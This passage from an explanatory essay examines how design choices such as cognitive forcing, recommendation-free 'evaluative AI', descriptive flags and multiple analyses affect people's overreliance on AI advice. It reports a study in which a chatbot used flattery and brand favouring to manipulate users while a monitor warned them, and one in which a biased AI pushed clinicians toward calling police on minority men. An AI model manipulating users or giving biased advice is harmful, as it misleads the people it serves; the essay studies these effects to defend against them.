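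But the applicant could not have worked out the other two by thinking harder, because only the lender had the scores. An omission can prompt an expert or a puzzle solver to think, but the person a decision is about can only ask for what is missing, so the lender would also have to give her an easy way to ask and a useful reply.

### Where forcing failed

More thinking did not help in an experiment on psychiatric emergencies either. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026), 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

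This is probably because participants had little to check the recommendations against. People could see the ingredient the AI had missed in the photograph of a meal, but no information about a patient shows for certain whether he will become violent. Bias is also hard to recognise in a single case because it is a pattern across many cases. A doctor who pauses to think about a biased recommendation may just find reasons to agree with it.

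Cognitive forcing has also failed without AI. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested doctors on written cases designed to provoke biased diagnoses and gave some of them a debiasing exercise. According to a summary on the patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, the exercise did not improve their accuracy, although the participants believed it worked. Users' opinions of a forcing design, favourable or not, are thus a poor guide to its effect.

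*Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing may even have worsened automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in longer conversations. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, monitored the conversation for manipulation. One group saw a warning whenever it detected any, and a second group also had to write a response. Two more groups learned about manipulation beforehand, one with a forcing step and one without, and a fifth group had no help.

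| | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a required response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Requiring a response to the warning added no detectable benefit, but it may not have done harm either, since the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance. If the researchers divided people evenly, each group had only 30 people.

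The warnings did not make people report more manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes, so a designer who tests only whether users can spot a bad answer could miss a design that works. The result also resembles the finding that the one-line warning about the apartment's bathrooms helped people more than the model's whole formula.

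### Taking away the recommendation

Forcing designs still give people an answer to accept. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, *evaluative AI*, in which the system makes no recommendation. A loan officer would name a hypothesis, such as "this applicant will repay", and the tool would show her the evidence for and against it. She could then do the same for the opposite hypothesis. Unlike the arguments for and against a chatbot's answer, this evidence does not start from a conclusion the AI has already reached.

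A simpler version of this idea protected people from a biased AI. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health crises. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased AI instead gave its advice as a descriptive flag, without telling them what to do, their decisions stayed unbiased.

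This large experiment succeeded on a problem much like the one on which the three forcing designs failed. The flags may have worked because people had to connect the information to a decision themselves. However, people who ignored the flags would also have kept their original decisions. Ignoring a flag is harmless when the AI is biased but wastes useful information when it is right, so designers would also need to know how often people act on a correct flag.

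An AI can also start from the user's own reasons. *AI, Help Me Think but for Myself* compares two assistants for investment decisions. ExtendAI built on each participant's rationale, while RecommendAI made recommendations. ExtendAI fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. But RecommendAI took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas, which is useful when their own reasoning has missed something.

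An AI can also withhold its verdict by asking a question. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at judging statements when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. They also cite research on learning from AI in which users remembered what they had read only if they had actively considered the recommendations. A loan officer who has to answer "Is this debt still open?" may be more likely to check the file than one who reads "The applicant has too much debt."

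Designs without recommendations may also benefit some people more than others. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support*, earlier research found that people with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations alone. Someone who doesn't want to weigh evidence may get little from a tool that offers only explanations.

### Showing more of the evidence

If partial explanations mislead, another remedy is to show some of what they leave out. An AI agent that analyses data makes many choices along the way, such as which cases to exclude, and other reasonable choices could have led to a different result. A report of one analysis hides this. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes an experiment in which people stated a belief, saw the results of one or more analyses, and stated their belief again. The paper measured reliance by the *weight of advice*, which is usually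 calculated as

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advised estimate − first estimate)*

Someone who first answers 10, sees an AI's estimate of 20 and changes her answer to 16 has moved 60% of the way towards the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.6. People who saw only one result moved towards it even though the researchers had chosen an extreme one. Seeing nine analyses instead of three lowered the weight of advice further (an effect of 0.20) but made the material harder to understand (0.22). The paper describes both effects as medium-sized and suggests that showing a sample of alternatives may be a good compromise.

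People sometimes relied less on a result without thinking more about it. When a result disagreed with their first belief, they gave it less weight and reported putting less effort into understanding it. They had apparently dismissed it, which would be a mistake whenever their first belief was wrong.

Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker recommend *progressive disclosure*, which starts with a simple explanation and gives more detail as users need it. The experiment on training data explanations suggests that this can help people take in more information, but whether it helps them reject wrong advice is less certain. The on-demand design in the meal experiment was similar in that people had to ask for the explanation, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the 30-second wait.

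PaperTrail, a 2026 interface for questions about research papers, breaks an AI's answer into claims and links each claim to evidence. Users trusted the AI less when they had these links but did not rely on it less, so a trust questionnaire alone would have made the design look successful. The links should make checking easier than a list of sources at the end of an answer, but readers still have to read a passage for each claim they check, and may prefer to accept an answer they doubt.

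### What does a forcing design cost?

Suppose a bank makes its loan officers wait 30 seconds for each recommendation. An officer who has four minutes for each file would lose an eighth of her time, or 50 minutes for every 100 files. If the tool is wrong about five of those files, and the wait reduces the share of wrong recommendations she follows from 64% to 48%, the wait would prevent about 0.8 errors.

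The wait could also make her reject good advice. If the five-point loss estimated from the meal experiment is real and applies here, it will make her get nearly five of the other 95 files wrong. Even if her time cost nothing, the design would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation were at least about six times as bad as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a bank's very large loans, but probably not of its small ones.

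These figures come from crowd workers looking at photographs of food, so we can't use them to predict what a loan officer would do. But as with two-sided arguments, making people stricter about accepting the tool's answers does more harm the more often the tool is right.

Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose the bank could pick out ten files that contained four of the five errors. Making the officer wait only on those files would take five minutes, prevent about 0.6 errors and introduce about 0.3 new ones. It might also annoy the officer less. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research that found repeated warnings lose their effect as people get used to them, although varying their appearance slows this.

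Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason proposed in 2025 that an AI adapt its explanations to the user's trust, supporting its advice when trust is low and either omitting explanations or arguing against the advice when trust is high. This addresses underreliance as well as overreliance, since a user who distrusts the system is most likely to reject a right answer. But the system has to estimate trust correctly, and trust can be low for good reason. If the loan officer distrusts the tool because it has just missed a repaid debt, a persuasive explanation may lead her to abandon a sound judgement.

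Choosing the ten files is also difficult. The tool's confidence score can help if it is lower when the tool is wrong, but it may not drop when the tool misses a repaid debt. The bank could look for other signs, such as a file updated since the tool last read it. It could then ask the officer to confirm the current debt before she sees the recommendation. This would take longer than a pause alone, but it would tell her what to check and where to look.
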